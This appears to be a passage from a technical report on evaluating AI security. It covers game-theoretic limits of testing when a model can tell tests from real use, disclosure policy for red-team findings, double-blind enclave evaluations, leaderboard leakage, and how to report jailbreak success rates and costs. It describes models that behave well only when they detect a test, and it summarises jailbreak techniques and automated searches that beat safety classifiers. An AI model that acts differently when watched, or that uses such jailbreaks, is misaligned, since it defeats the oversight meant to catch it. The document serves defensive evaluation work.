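Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out what a test can show in this situation. In their example, a company tries a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, rejects it if it writes insecure code even once, and otherwise uses it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is an even chance that the assistant favours insecure code. If such an assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time regardless of circumstances, it would almost certainly fail, so a pass would cut the chance that the company has one to less than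 1 in 20,000.

Suppose the assistant acts as if it wanted to get as much insecure code as possible into use, but can't tell tests from real work. Its best policy is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it produces about ten insecure pieces of code in use. The test still helps, because it catches the assistant most of the time and forces it to behave well on nearly every task. If the assistant can always tell the difference, it behaves perfectly in all 1,000 tests and the company learns nothing about what it will do later.

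In some intermediate cases, real work often contains something that no test contains, such as a login to a live customer database. The assistant can misbehave only when it sees such a login, so running more tests makes no difference. If some tests are recognizable as tests but real work is never recognizable as real, the assistant may do best to misbehave whenever it sees no sign of a test, and a realistic test can catch it. Testers usually try to remove artificial details from their tests. The model suggests that they should also look for what real work contains that their tests lack, and either add it to the tests or keep it away from the assistant.

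Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues more generally that if a model's behaviour can depend on signs of testing, a perfect score can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when those signs are present. His theorem assumes that two such models exist, so it describes the problem precisely but doesn't show how common it is. To show that the second kind of model is possible, he trained a small Llama model to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. It did this perfectly with the original wording, but when he reworded the announcements, it gave the right label in only 16% of cases, mostly because it stopped giving labels at all. Testers can easily expose a switch this crude by varying the wording, though a more careful builder could train on many wordings.

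He also derives a limit that testers can use on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. The less the model can learn about whether it is under test, the smaller that difference can be. Suppose nobody who sees exactly what the model sees could sort an even mixture of tests and real tasks with more than 55% accuracy. Then no kind of misbehaviour can be more than ten percentage points more common in real tasks than in tests. If a model misbehaved in 12% of real tasks and never in tests, someone could guess "real" whenever it misbehaved and "test" otherwise, and would be right 56% of the time, more than the assumed 55%.

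The company can try this by mixing its test messages with real office mail and asking people, or another AI model, to sort them. If they sort 90% correctly, the tests need to look more like office mail before anyone relies on the results. If they do no better than chance, the company can be somewhat reassured, but the model under test may still detect details that the sorters missed.

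## Deciding what to publish and what to hold back

After the tests, customers of the company with the email assistant want enough detail to judge whether the results are meaningful. An attacker would want the list of unfixed gaps. The filter's vendor would want the test messages, because a filter trained on them would score very well on the next test.

A company that hides its test protocol from attackers is relying on three claims: that publication would tell an attacker something he couldn't find out cheaply, that it would lead him to a gap that is still open when he gets there, and that the damage would outweigh the benefit of letting outsiders check the work. All three have to hold, because the expected harm is a product:

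expected harm = chance that he wouldn't have found the gap anyway × chance that it is still open × damage

Suppose a break-in would cost the company $1 million, and the two chances are 30% and 20%. Multiplying the three numbers gives an expected harm from publishing of $60,000. If outside readers have a 10% chance of spotting a mistake in the test that would otherwise lead to a similar break-in, their scrutiny is worth $100,000, and the company should publish. Nobody will know these numbers well, but if any one of the first three is very small, the case for secrecy fails.

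### What an attacker could find out anyway

Attackers can probe the system or practise on a copy to learn most of what a general description of a test contains. Knowing the design of a defence helps them, but a full description of MELON raised the search program's success rate only from 76% of tasks to 95%.

Publishing exact test items saves an attacker more work, because a language model can use them to write new attacks, as one did with the data from the email contest. A model that had never seen the contest data would probably have written some working attacks too, so the release accounts for only part of the first model's success.

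*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that applies twelve jailbreak techniques to 264 harmful requests. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the test, takes all its techniques from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but does not disclose which ones it chose. An attacker can read the same papers. He could also download the eight open-weight models in the test and try the techniques on them. Hiding the choice makes him search longer, which is only a modest protection if he is patient.

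The claim is much more convincing for a list of unrepaired gaps, or for a new attack that took a skilled red team months to develop. In the earlier calculation, such a list was worth about four tries, which matters a great deal to someone who risks arrest on each one.

### Whether the gap is still open when he gets there

If a developer fixes a weakness before the report comes out, readers learn about a weakness that no longer exists. But developers can't fix copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Maple and colleagues give this as a reason for caution, and all eight of their models are open-weight.

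Some weaknesses remain because nobody knows how to fix them. No defence in the adaptive tests described earlier stopped prompt injection while leaving the assistant fully useful. But attackers already know that prompt injection works, so they learn little from a report that only confirms it. Publishing is dangerous when the report describes a specific, new and reliable attack on a weakness that will last.

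Researchers faced a similar problem with DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, researchers reported that AI design tools could produce variants that the software missed. According to Microsoft, whose researchers took part, thousands of variants got through, and a team from several sectors then developed and deployed an update that closed a critical gap. The researchers published the finding and the general approach, but placed the sensitive data and code with an independent biosecurity organisation, which vets applicants and restricts the more hazardous tiers to fewer people. This let other scientists judge the work without the paper serving as a set of instructions.

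Keeping quiet about a gap can also leave it unfixed, as Britain's silence about radar-reflecting foil probably did. A company that tells nobody about the invitation gap, not even its own filter vendor, runs a similar risk.

### What outside readers find

The best argument for openness is the work of researchers who break published defences. Tramèr's and Nasr's teams could break these defences because the designers had described both the defences and how they tested them. If the designers had published only the scores, their customers might still believe those scores.

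The systems attacked were mostly research prototypes, so publishing the attacks endangered few people. Publishing the same attack on a product that handles payroll would need more care. Even then, the vendor can't count on being the first to find the flaw, and customers who never hear of it can't protect themselves.

Kerckhoffs's principle supports the same position, because it allows only secrets that the owner can replace. Test items meet this condition because the tester can write new ones, but a gap in the filter's coverage does not.

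Most current reports omit details that security gives no good reason to withhold. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Knowing the limit on answer length doesn't help an attacker much, but a critic needs it to work out why two scores disagree.

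Secrecy can also weaken the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, quote Anthropic staff on an early outside audit. After reading the final report, the staff realised that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of independence, and suggest giving evaluators more information about the model instead.

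They also take seriously the view that the public should be able to see how evaluators work. Their compromise is to match secrecy to the sensitivity of the subject, and perhaps to have an official body accredit evaluators whose methods the public can't inspect. Accreditation would help with incompetent evaluators but would do less about honest mistakes. Capable researchers wrote up all of Tramèr's and Nasr's targets, and even those turned out to contain such mistakes.

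None of the outsiders described so far, from North Vietnamese missile crews to the customers of Scan4You, is known to have found a weakness by reading a published test protocol. Attackers seldom reveal their methods, so this is weak evidence that publishing protocols is safe. The clearest case of someone exploiting a published protocol is Volkswagen, which was a supplier rather than an outsider.

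### Training on the items and aiming at the gaps

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen needed its detailed knowledge of the emissions test to write software that recognised it so precisely. That is plausible, but an AI developer may not need software to recognise a test. The researchers point out that the developer usually knows when an outside evaluation is taking place and controls the system throughout, whereas Volkswagen's cars were in other people's possession.

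"Preventing manipulation", a common reason for secrecy, covers two different dangers. A developer may train on the test items, deliberately or because they appeared in a large collection of text, and the score will then overstate how well the model does on anything else. Or an attacker may learn what the test missed and exploit it, in which case the score is still accurate but no longer predicts what will happen to customers.

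Whether to share information with the developer depends on what the tester wants to prevent. To prevent training on the test items, the tester has to keep them from the developer above all, though a university critic could safely see them if he kept them to himself. To prevent attacks, the tester should tell the developer about weaknesses before anyone else, because only the developer can repair the model. A single confidentiality rule will therefore fail in one of these cases. Withholding everything from the developer leaves weaknesses unrepaired, while sharing everything lets the developer train on the test items, which makes the test less useful over time.

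Maple and colleagues deal with this by telling developers how a failure works in general and which safety property it affects, without sharing the test prompts. A tester can also give the developer a few failed items and never use them again. If 40 of the company's 1,000 messages got past the filter, the company might send the vendor ten of them, covering each kind of failure, and replace those ten before the next test. It can then use the other 30 to check whether the vendor fixed the weakness or only blocked the ten messages it was sent.

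The two reasons for secrecy also stop applying at different times. A tester can publish test items once they are retired, and an attack once the gap it exploits is closed. The tester therefore needs to know which reason applies to know when secrecy can end.

### What each part of a test gives away

A test report has several parts, and publishing one doesn't commit the tester to publishing the rest.

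| Part | What an opponent gains | What a developer gains | What a critic gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method: kinds of attack, access and budget | Hints about what nobody tried | A general idea of what to prepare for | The chance to notice what the test left out |
| Scoring rules | Very little | Possible ways to raise the score without improving the system | A check that a "success" is a real one |
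| Aggregate results | An idea of which product is weakest | A comparison with rivals | A basis for comparing products |
| Exact items | Ready-made attacks, if the items are attacks | Answers to memorise | The chance to rerun the test and find errors |
| Attack transformations | A tool for making more attacks | Material for a general repair, or a narrow filter | The chance to try them on other systems |
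| Known failures | A way in until someone repairs them | A list of things to repair | Evidence of what the score means in practice |

An attack transformation is a template or program that turns a plain harmful request into a jailbreak. It is usually more dangerous than the items made with it, because a good template works for almost any request and each item contains only one.

Developers can sometimes exploit scoring rules. In an example from Bucknall and colleagues, a developer who knows that the evaluator will measure only the share of harmful cases a classifier catches can raise that share by flagging more of everything. Hiding the rule would help little, because a sensible developer would guess it. It is better for the tester to count false alarms as well and publish both measures, because a classifier that flags everything would then get a bad false-alarm score.

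The method is the hardest part to decide on, because critics need it most and it can also reveal a blind spot. If the company lists ten kinds of attack and leaves out invitations, an attacker who has thought of invitations will notice, but so will a customer, a rival vendor or a student, who might write to the company. Whether an attacker or one of the others notices first depends on how many of each read the report, which nobody has measured. An attacker can find the gap with a dozen messages anyway, so publishing the method probably helps people who would otherwise never have looked more than it helps attackers.

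Published results can also be more or less detailed. An overall score for each model is enough for a buyer, and at most helps an attacker choose which one to try first. A table of how well each technique worked on each model for each type of harm would save an attacker a good deal of trial and error.

### What testers do in practice

The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024) said in February 2024 that it planned to publish a selection of its results but kept the details of its methods "confidential to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". The institute was about three months old and had two dozen researchers, so a blanket rule was an understandable precaution. But it didn't explain whether it expected developers or attackers to do the manipulating, and outsiders had little way to judge the results it did release.

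The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, has since become more open about how it works. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its types of test, its tiers of effort and how it scores answers. The institute has also released Inspect, the software it uses to write its tests, for anyone to use. It still wanted guarantees that developers would not log its prompts, and it wanted to give companies enough information to trust and act on the results without revealing its full methodology. This position is more useful because the software and general approach are open to criticism while the test items stay private.

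The AI Security Institute also belongs to an international network with members from ten jurisdictions, including Canada, Japan and the United States. Canada's industry department, ISED, contributed *What information should AI evaluators share?* to the network's series on good practice. The paper recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with exceptions for datasets with dangerous contents, adversarial findings that would help malicious users, and test sets that might end up in training data. It also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix the system.

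ISED is stricter about adversarial testing than its default suggests. It advises evaluators to withhold from the public every feature of the metrics, protocol and test sets that could help a malicious user. Taken literally, this would prevent testers from publishing most of their method, since almost any description of a test helps an attacker slightly. Testers need some threshold, such as withholding only information that would save an attacker more than a few days' work.

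#### MLCommons

Maple and colleagues have written one of the most detailed disclosure policies for an AI benchmark. They publish each model's overall grade and its resilience gap, which is the fall in its rate of safe responses when a jailbreak is added. Across the eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. They also publish their classification of attacks, their scoring rubric, the error rates of their automated judges, and the models' average results for each type of harm and category of attack.

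MLCommons withholds the specific attacks, the altered prompts, the code, and the automated judges' prompts and decision thresholds. Authorised auditors and researchers can apply to see these, and so far a member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks. MLCommons argues that attackers could misuse the material and that developers could train their models against it. The second reason is more persuasive, because attackers can already read the sources of all the techniques, but a developer who knew which twelve were in the test could block those twelve and rise in the ranking. MLCommons cites research that found most public benchmarks stop being informative almost immediately.

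Results for each model on each type of harm are missing for a different reason. Maple and colleagues could not give reliable margins of error, because there were only 24 requests for each type and the automated judges made more errors than MLCommons had set as its target. They plan to publish these figures once they can, except for weapons capable of mass harm, where they expect to keep publishing only averages. They at first treated the results on child sexual exploitation as equally sensitive. Child-safety experts then told them that figures for each model would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse, so they now expect to release those figures.

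They judge each release by its worst realistic harm rather than its expected harm, because they can't take back a published result. This standard is reasonable for weapons, where the probabilities are guesses and the damage could be enormous. For ordinary office software, it would forbid nearly every release, because someone can always imagine a disastrous use.

Withholding the jailbreak templates makes it harder for critics to check the findings. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of the request inside it. Outsiders with the templates could check this in an afternoon by wrapping harmless requests in them. Without the templates, they have to apply for access or use other jailbreaks and hope that they are similar.

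#### Gray Swan

Gray Swan publishes a report on each model it tests but keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. It collects attacks through public contests. In the November 2026 contest, 1,179 people broke at least one model, and each of them knows what worked. Keeping the items private therefore does much more to prevent training from inflating the scores than to protect the models from attackers.

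Gray Swan also shares some of its data under controlled conditions. NIST, the US standards agency, announced that its AI centre would receive data from one of the company's contests, including the strategies participants submitted, and use it to improve its own security measurements. This gives at least one independent body a chance to check the analysis.

### A test that neither side can read

Testing a closed model can expose private test items, because the evaluator normally sends prompts to the developer's own servers, where the developer could record them. Some developers promise to keep no records, but Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators have no good way to verify this. For this reason, the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private items off company servers.

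In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced a trial of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a leading company's proprietary model. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used MLCommons prompts that no model had ever processed. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

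The trial depended on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how the two sides use one:

1. One side rents the enclave and starts it. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip produces a fingerprint of all the software that is running and signs it with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built in. Both sides compare the fingerprint with the one they expect.
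3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted. Each side reviews the other's code and has to approve it before anything runs.
4. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

The review in the third step is awkward because the code for running a model may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. These functions are basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send anything out of the machine, so the evaluator knows that the hidden code can't leak the prompts.

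The trial did not fully meet this standard. Google's engineers found it too difficult to rewrite all the code that runs Gemini using only approved functions, so part of it remained uninspected and unrestricted. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. The fingerprint was also less informative than it should have been. Anyone can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but nobody outside Google can build an identical copy, because Google's private signing keys go into each version. An evaluator could therefore confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but couldn't derive the fingerprint from the source code.

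Google's own services also signed and checked the report that contained the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. They argue more generally that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against the user. That is less reassuring here because Google was the cloud provider and also had a stake in the outcome, since the model under test was its own.

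Even so, AVERI's prompts were much safer than they would have been under an ordinary promise not to keep records. Google could have read them only by deliberately building a leak into its software, whereas ordinary logging can expose prompts by accident, which is probably the more common problem. The arrangement is also much more advanced than the 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute, which used an old public model (GPT-2) and five rows of a public dataset. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. Larger models will also need many linked machines, and the trial used a single graphics processor.

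A double-blind test keeps the developer from training on the test prompts, but the developer still needs details of any failure to fix it. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor Gemini's responses. If the evaluators found a serious failure, they would still have to decide how much to tell Google. A buyer would also want proof that the model tested in the enclave was the one on sale. Bucknall and colleagues warn that developers could switch versions between a test and release, and suggest giving each version a unique identifier that reveals nothing else about it.

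### How a hidden test leaks through its scores

A vendor can learn from a hidden test without seeing any of its items. Suppose the company lets vendors submit verdicts of "harmful" or "harmless" on 1,000 numbered messages, and tells them only what percentage they got right. A vendor submits 500 sets of verdicts chosen by coin toss, and each set scores about 50%, give or take 1.6 points. They then reverse every verdict in the sets that scored below 50%, keep the sets that scored above it, and take a majority vote on each message.

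Each adjusted set is right only about 51.3% of the time, but a majority vote of 500 such sets is right on about 71% of the messages. The vendor has not read any of the messages, and on new mail he would still do no better than chance.

Even an honest vendor does something similar if it tries 500 small changes to a real filter and keeps those that raise the score. Some of the changes will be real improvements, and others will happen to suit these particular messages. Choosing the best of several versions has the same effect. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one laboratory had tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. If 27 equally good filters each get 90% of the 1,000 messages right on average, and their errors are independent, the highest score will overstate that filter's accuracy by nearly two percentage points.

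In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard rule called the Ladder that limits this kind of leak. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the vendor's previous best by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of six points and a starting score of 50%, the chance that any of the 500 coin-toss submissions would change what the vendor sees is only about 4%. He can't tell which submissions scored slightly above half, so he can't combine them.

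Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the best score on the board stays close to the true one even if the vendor designs every submission using all the earlier feedback. The possible error grows extremely slowly with the number of submissions. It shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of test items, so halving it takes about eight times as many items. The protection also has a drawback for vendors, because one who improves his filter by three points gets no sign of it.

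The Ladder assumes that vendors see only scores. Vendors who also receive the messages can train on them directly. If the company tells vendors which verdicts were wrong, they can work out the correct verdict for every message from a single submission.

### Keeping the secret replaceable

Testers can slow the leak by changing the items between rounds. Suppose the company has a pool of 10,000 messages and uses 500 in each round. If it retires messages after use, the pool lasts for 20 rounds. If it instead draws at random from the full pool every time, about 40% of the messages in the eleventh round will have appeared in an earlier one. Retiring items makes rounds harder to compare, since one set may be easier than another, but the company can measure the difference by running an unchanged older filter on each new set.

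Testers can publish retired items so that critics can examine them. ISED recommends holding back part of every dataset as a control. Suppose a tester splits 1,000 items at random, publishing 500 and hiding the rest, and a model gets 95% right on the published items and 85% on the hidden ones. The gap is more than five times its standard error. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it, so the model has probably trained on the published half. ISED adds that developers can use published items to generate similar ones, so a tester who wants to reduce contamination substantially has to hide a large share of the set.

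A tester can also generate items on demand, with a program that varies the sender, the wording and the instruction's hiding place. The company could publish this program and keep only the random draw secret, much as an inspector announces the odds of a visit but hides the date. A vendor who trains on the program's output will get better at everything the program varies, so the danger is in what it leaves fixed. If it never produces an invitation, for example, scores will rise while the invitation gap remains, but critics can at least read the program and point this out.

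#### Proving what the test was

When test items are secret, a tester who dislikes a result could replace some of them or change the pass mark afterwards, and nobody outside would know. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. Before the test, the tester puts the items, scoring rules and pass mark in one file, adds a long random string, and computes the file's hash, the same kind of fingerprint that identifies a model file. He publishes only the hash. When he later releases the file, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that nothing has changed.

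The random string stops people from guessing the contents. If the tester hashed only the pass mark, a vendor could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. A random string of 128 bits or more creates too many possibilities to try.

The tester may want to show a critic one message without releasing the other 999. He can hash each message with its own random string, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat until a single hash is left, which he publishes. To prove that a message was in the test, he shows the message, its random string and the ten or so other hashes needed to recompute the published one. A critic could choose 50 messages at random and check whether the tester labelled them correctly, and the rest would stay usable.

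The UK institute already writes its methods and draft reports before it gets access to a model. Publishing a hash of those documents at that point would take almost no effort and would let outsiders confirm later that the plan came first. A red team can also publish a hash of its description of an unrepaired gap, to prove that it had found the gap by that date without revealing what the gap is.

A commitment doesn't prove that the test was any good, or that the tester didn't give the items to a favoured vendor. He could also commit to five different tests and later open only the one with the result he liked. He should therefore announce how many commitments he has made and eventually open them all.

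### A procedure for deciding

The tester takes the parts of the report one at a time and starts from the assumption that he will publish each of them.

1. **Who could misuse it?** If the tester can't name a person and describe what he would do, he publishes. This covers the model version, the settings, the number of attempts, the sample size and the error rate of the scoring.
2. **Is the danger that a developer will train on it?** The tester then hides the items from the developer as well as the public, lets an independent reviewer see them, publishes a commitment, and sets a date for retiring them.
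3. **Is the danger that an attacker will use it?** The tester estimates what it would cost him to find out for himself. If the answer is a few days and little risk, secrecy isn't worth much, and the tester publishes after giving the owner a short time to respond.
4. **If it would cost the attacker a lot, can the owner repair it?** If so, the tester tells the owner at once, agrees a deadline, and publishes the details after the repair. A deadline matters because an owner who can delay publication indefinitely has less reason to hurry.
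5. **If nobody can repair it soon,** the tester gives the details only to vetted people who can use them for defence, and publishes the existence and seriousness of the problem. The owner should also restrict the system, since an attacker may find the gap without help.
6. **What will readers be told about the omissions?** The tester lists what he has withheld, the reason, who has seen it, and when he will reconsider.

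A developer may want to remove embarrassing findings in the name of security, so someone also has to settle disputes between the developer and the tester. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. The developer sees the report before publication and has a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether the removals affect the conclusions. These terms would suit most outside tests.

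For the email assistant, the company following this procedure publishes some parts of the test and withholds others. It first stops the assistant from opening invitations. This fix takes a day, so the company has no reason to wait longer before publishing its method and scoring rules, including the fact that the filter reads only message text. It withholds the unused test messages from the vendor, publishes their hash, and releases each batch after retiring it.

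Its red team's best attack is harder to deal with. Suppose the attack is a template that beats the underlying model in most attempts, took three months to develop, and would work against every other customer of the same model. The company can't repair the model, so it should send the template to the model's developer with a deadline and, in the meantime, require a person to approve any email the assistant drafts to someone outside the company. If the deadline passes and the model is still vulnerable, the company has to weigh the other customers' need for a warning against the help the template would give attackers. It can usually publish a warning that includes the success rate and advice to restrict outgoing email but leaves out the template.

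## Stating the result and deciding when to test again

The company has to state its result in a way that customers can rely on, and decide how long they can rely on it. Suppose the testers sent the assistant 300 attacks and none succeeded. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the testers can rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. For any large number n of attacks without a success, this upper limit is close to 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

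A rate of 1% could still be disastrous, since an attacker who sent 300 messages would get in 95% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent and that the testers noticed every success. If the 300 attacks were ten rewordings each of 30 templates, and rewordings tend to fail together, the testers have closer to 30 independent attempts and a limit near 10%. Graders can also miss successes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their automated grader against human reviewers and found that it missed 24% of real jailbreaks. At that miss rate, the limit for 300 attempts rises from 1% to 1.3%.

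These corrections are small compared with the effect of the opponent choosing his attacks differently. Timm's team, at the research non-profit FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-plays, fake authority and text encodings. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer assembled 500 more from the same blocks. The team called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as biological weapons or hacking.

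| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Someone who had only the random results for Gemini would have put the success rate below 3% at 95% confidence. That is correct for random combinations, but the expert's rate was 46%. The random test couldn't predict how often a skilled attacker would succeed, but it was useful for locating weaknesses, because the domains where it did best were mostly those where the expert did best too.

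Both zeros have the same limitation. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that a program revises using the model's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. The UK AI Security Institute's red team did not have this restriction. According to Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's report, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those particular jailbreaks before release, so Timm's team tested a repaired model, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

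### Writing a claim that can be used

A useful claim about a test result first defines what counts as success. Shortly after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic disputed a report that someone had jailbroken it, according to SecurityWeek. Such disputes are hard to settle if the developer and the attacker mean different things by "jailbreak". Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

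The claim should describe the strongest attack that the testers tried, because an average over weak attacks can hide it. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that both models resisted most attacks, but most of the successful ones came from programs that kept revising their attempts. Readers also need to know what the attacker knew, what he could access, and how much effort he put in.

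The best way to show an attacker's effort is a curve of successes against attempts, hours or computing power. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that receive the same harmful request up to ten times. One complies immediately and the other only on the tenth attempt. The attack success rate at ten attempts is 100% for both, but a curve would show that the first model complied sooner.

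Some researchers compress the curve into one number. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives each successful attack less credit the more steps it took. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per goal by the success rate, then divides the result by the same figure for the undefended model. If an attacker sends an average of 50 messages per goal and achieves a quarter of them, each success takes 200 messages. If each success takes ten messages without the defence, the defence scores 20. The score is easy to understand, but the same 200 could mean that every goal is fairly hard or that a quarter are easy and the rest impossible. A company would respond very differently to those two cases, so it should see the curve.

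Finally, the testers list the inputs, languages and kinds of attacker that they knowingly left out of the tests, though they can't list attacks they haven't thought of.

Here is how the company might describe its tests badly:

> Our assistant is protected against prompt injection. In rigorous testing, it blocked more than 99.9% of over 18,000 attacks.

And here is a better description of the same tests:

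> From 2 to 13 November 2026 we tested version 4.2 of the assistant with the settings our staff use. We counted an attack as successful if it got the contents of a planted file out of the company. None of 300 attacks drawn at random from public collections succeeded. We then ran an automated search for attacks. It had the filter's documentation and a copy of the filter to practise on, but could not see the assistant's standing instructions. It tried to steal 40 files, with up to 500 messages for each. It stole none within 10 messages, 3 within 100 and 7 within 500, and the number was still rising at the end. We did not test images, languages other than English, attacks spread over several emails, or attackers with a staff login, and we used no human red team. This result expires when we change the model or the filter, and on 13 May 2027 at the latest.

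The 99.9% is accurate. Almost all of the search's nearly 18,000 messages failed, and the company added the 300 old attacks to the total. But a customer can't work out from the first version that an attacker with 500 messages per file got seven of the 40 files, or that the true share for files like these is probably between 9% and 32%.

The second version is also easier to apply. A customer whose mail server locks out each sender after ten suspicious messages can use the result for ten, which is none of 40. The true share could still be as high as 7%, and an attacker can send from more than one address. A customer with an office in Lisbon can see that nobody has tested Portuguese.

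A company may fear that a candid claim will lose it sales to a rival that makes the first kind of claim. Buyers can reduce that pressure by asking every vendor for the same five items. FAR.AI was brief and candid in its own publicity. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the two best models' results and adds, "That is not a certificate of safety."

### What it costs to find an attack

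No developer has shown that its model can't be jailbroken, so testers increasingly report how much work a jailbreak takes. The best-known measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The Institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would get two leading models to help with biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for the second, which was released six months later.

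The safeguards clearly improved, but the factor of 40 is hard to interpret. On the first model the experts used an already public weakness, whereas on the second they had to invent an attack. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent finding that weakness. The comparison also covers only two models, in one of the most heavily defended subjects.

Other jailbreaks took much less time. One model that took five hours to jailbreak for biological requests took 10 minutes for a different kind of harmful request. An open-weight model took 20 minutes. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies said that the latest models from different developers might take his team from 30 minutes to five hours. A buyer who reads that a model withstood seven hours of expert attack also needs to know which kind of harmful request the experts tested.

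The institute later needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Hacking and biology have different safeguards, so the six hours shouldn't be read as a decline from the earlier seven.

#### Costs in dollars

Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker using their tools would spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they could give only a lower limit of about $14,200.

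That limit comes from the rule of three. Finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try more than 300 combinations on average. Both the rate and the limit apply only to an attacker who draws at random from the same pool. A cleverer attacker might need far fewer tries.

The dollar figures also depend on how the imagined attacker works. For hacking requests to Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement gave a cost of $24. The technical report also estimates the cost for an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, then spends more only on the promising ones, and it counts near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery. That attacker would pay $206, or $954 without the cheap first check. The models ranked in the same order under every method, so these figures are better for ranking models than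 for predicting what an attacker would pay.

The cost of developing an attack can matter more than the cost of running it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that an automated search beat Anthropic's constitutional classifiers for about $330. A year earlier, 3,700 hours of public testing had produced only one universal jailbreak against these filters. But the $330 excludes months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. The search also sent 660,000 queries from accounts exempt from bans. The attack would have cost an ordinary criminal much more, at least until someone supplied a working program.

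The effort an attack takes can also be measured by how much computation it uses. This allows comparisons between very different methods, although it leaves out human labour. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that making a model larger increased the computation needed for some attacks much more than for others. Reaching a 50% success rate with a method that follows the model's gradients took 20 times as much computation on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. With ready-made jailbreak templates, it took only 2.8 times as much. Templates already needed less computation, so a sensible attacker would use them and face only the smaller increase. A claim about the effort needed to attack a system should therefore report the working attack that takes the least effort.

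#### When attackers share what they find

The cost of finding an attack is a sound measure of protection only if each attacker has to pay it. If somebody shares a jailbreak, the cost for each user is

cost per user = cost of finding it ÷ number of users + cost of using it

Suppose an expert charges $150 an hour and needs seven hours to find an attack. That costs $1,050, or about $1 per person if 1,000 people use the attack. Those who use it later would face something closer to the institute's 10 minutes with a public weakness.

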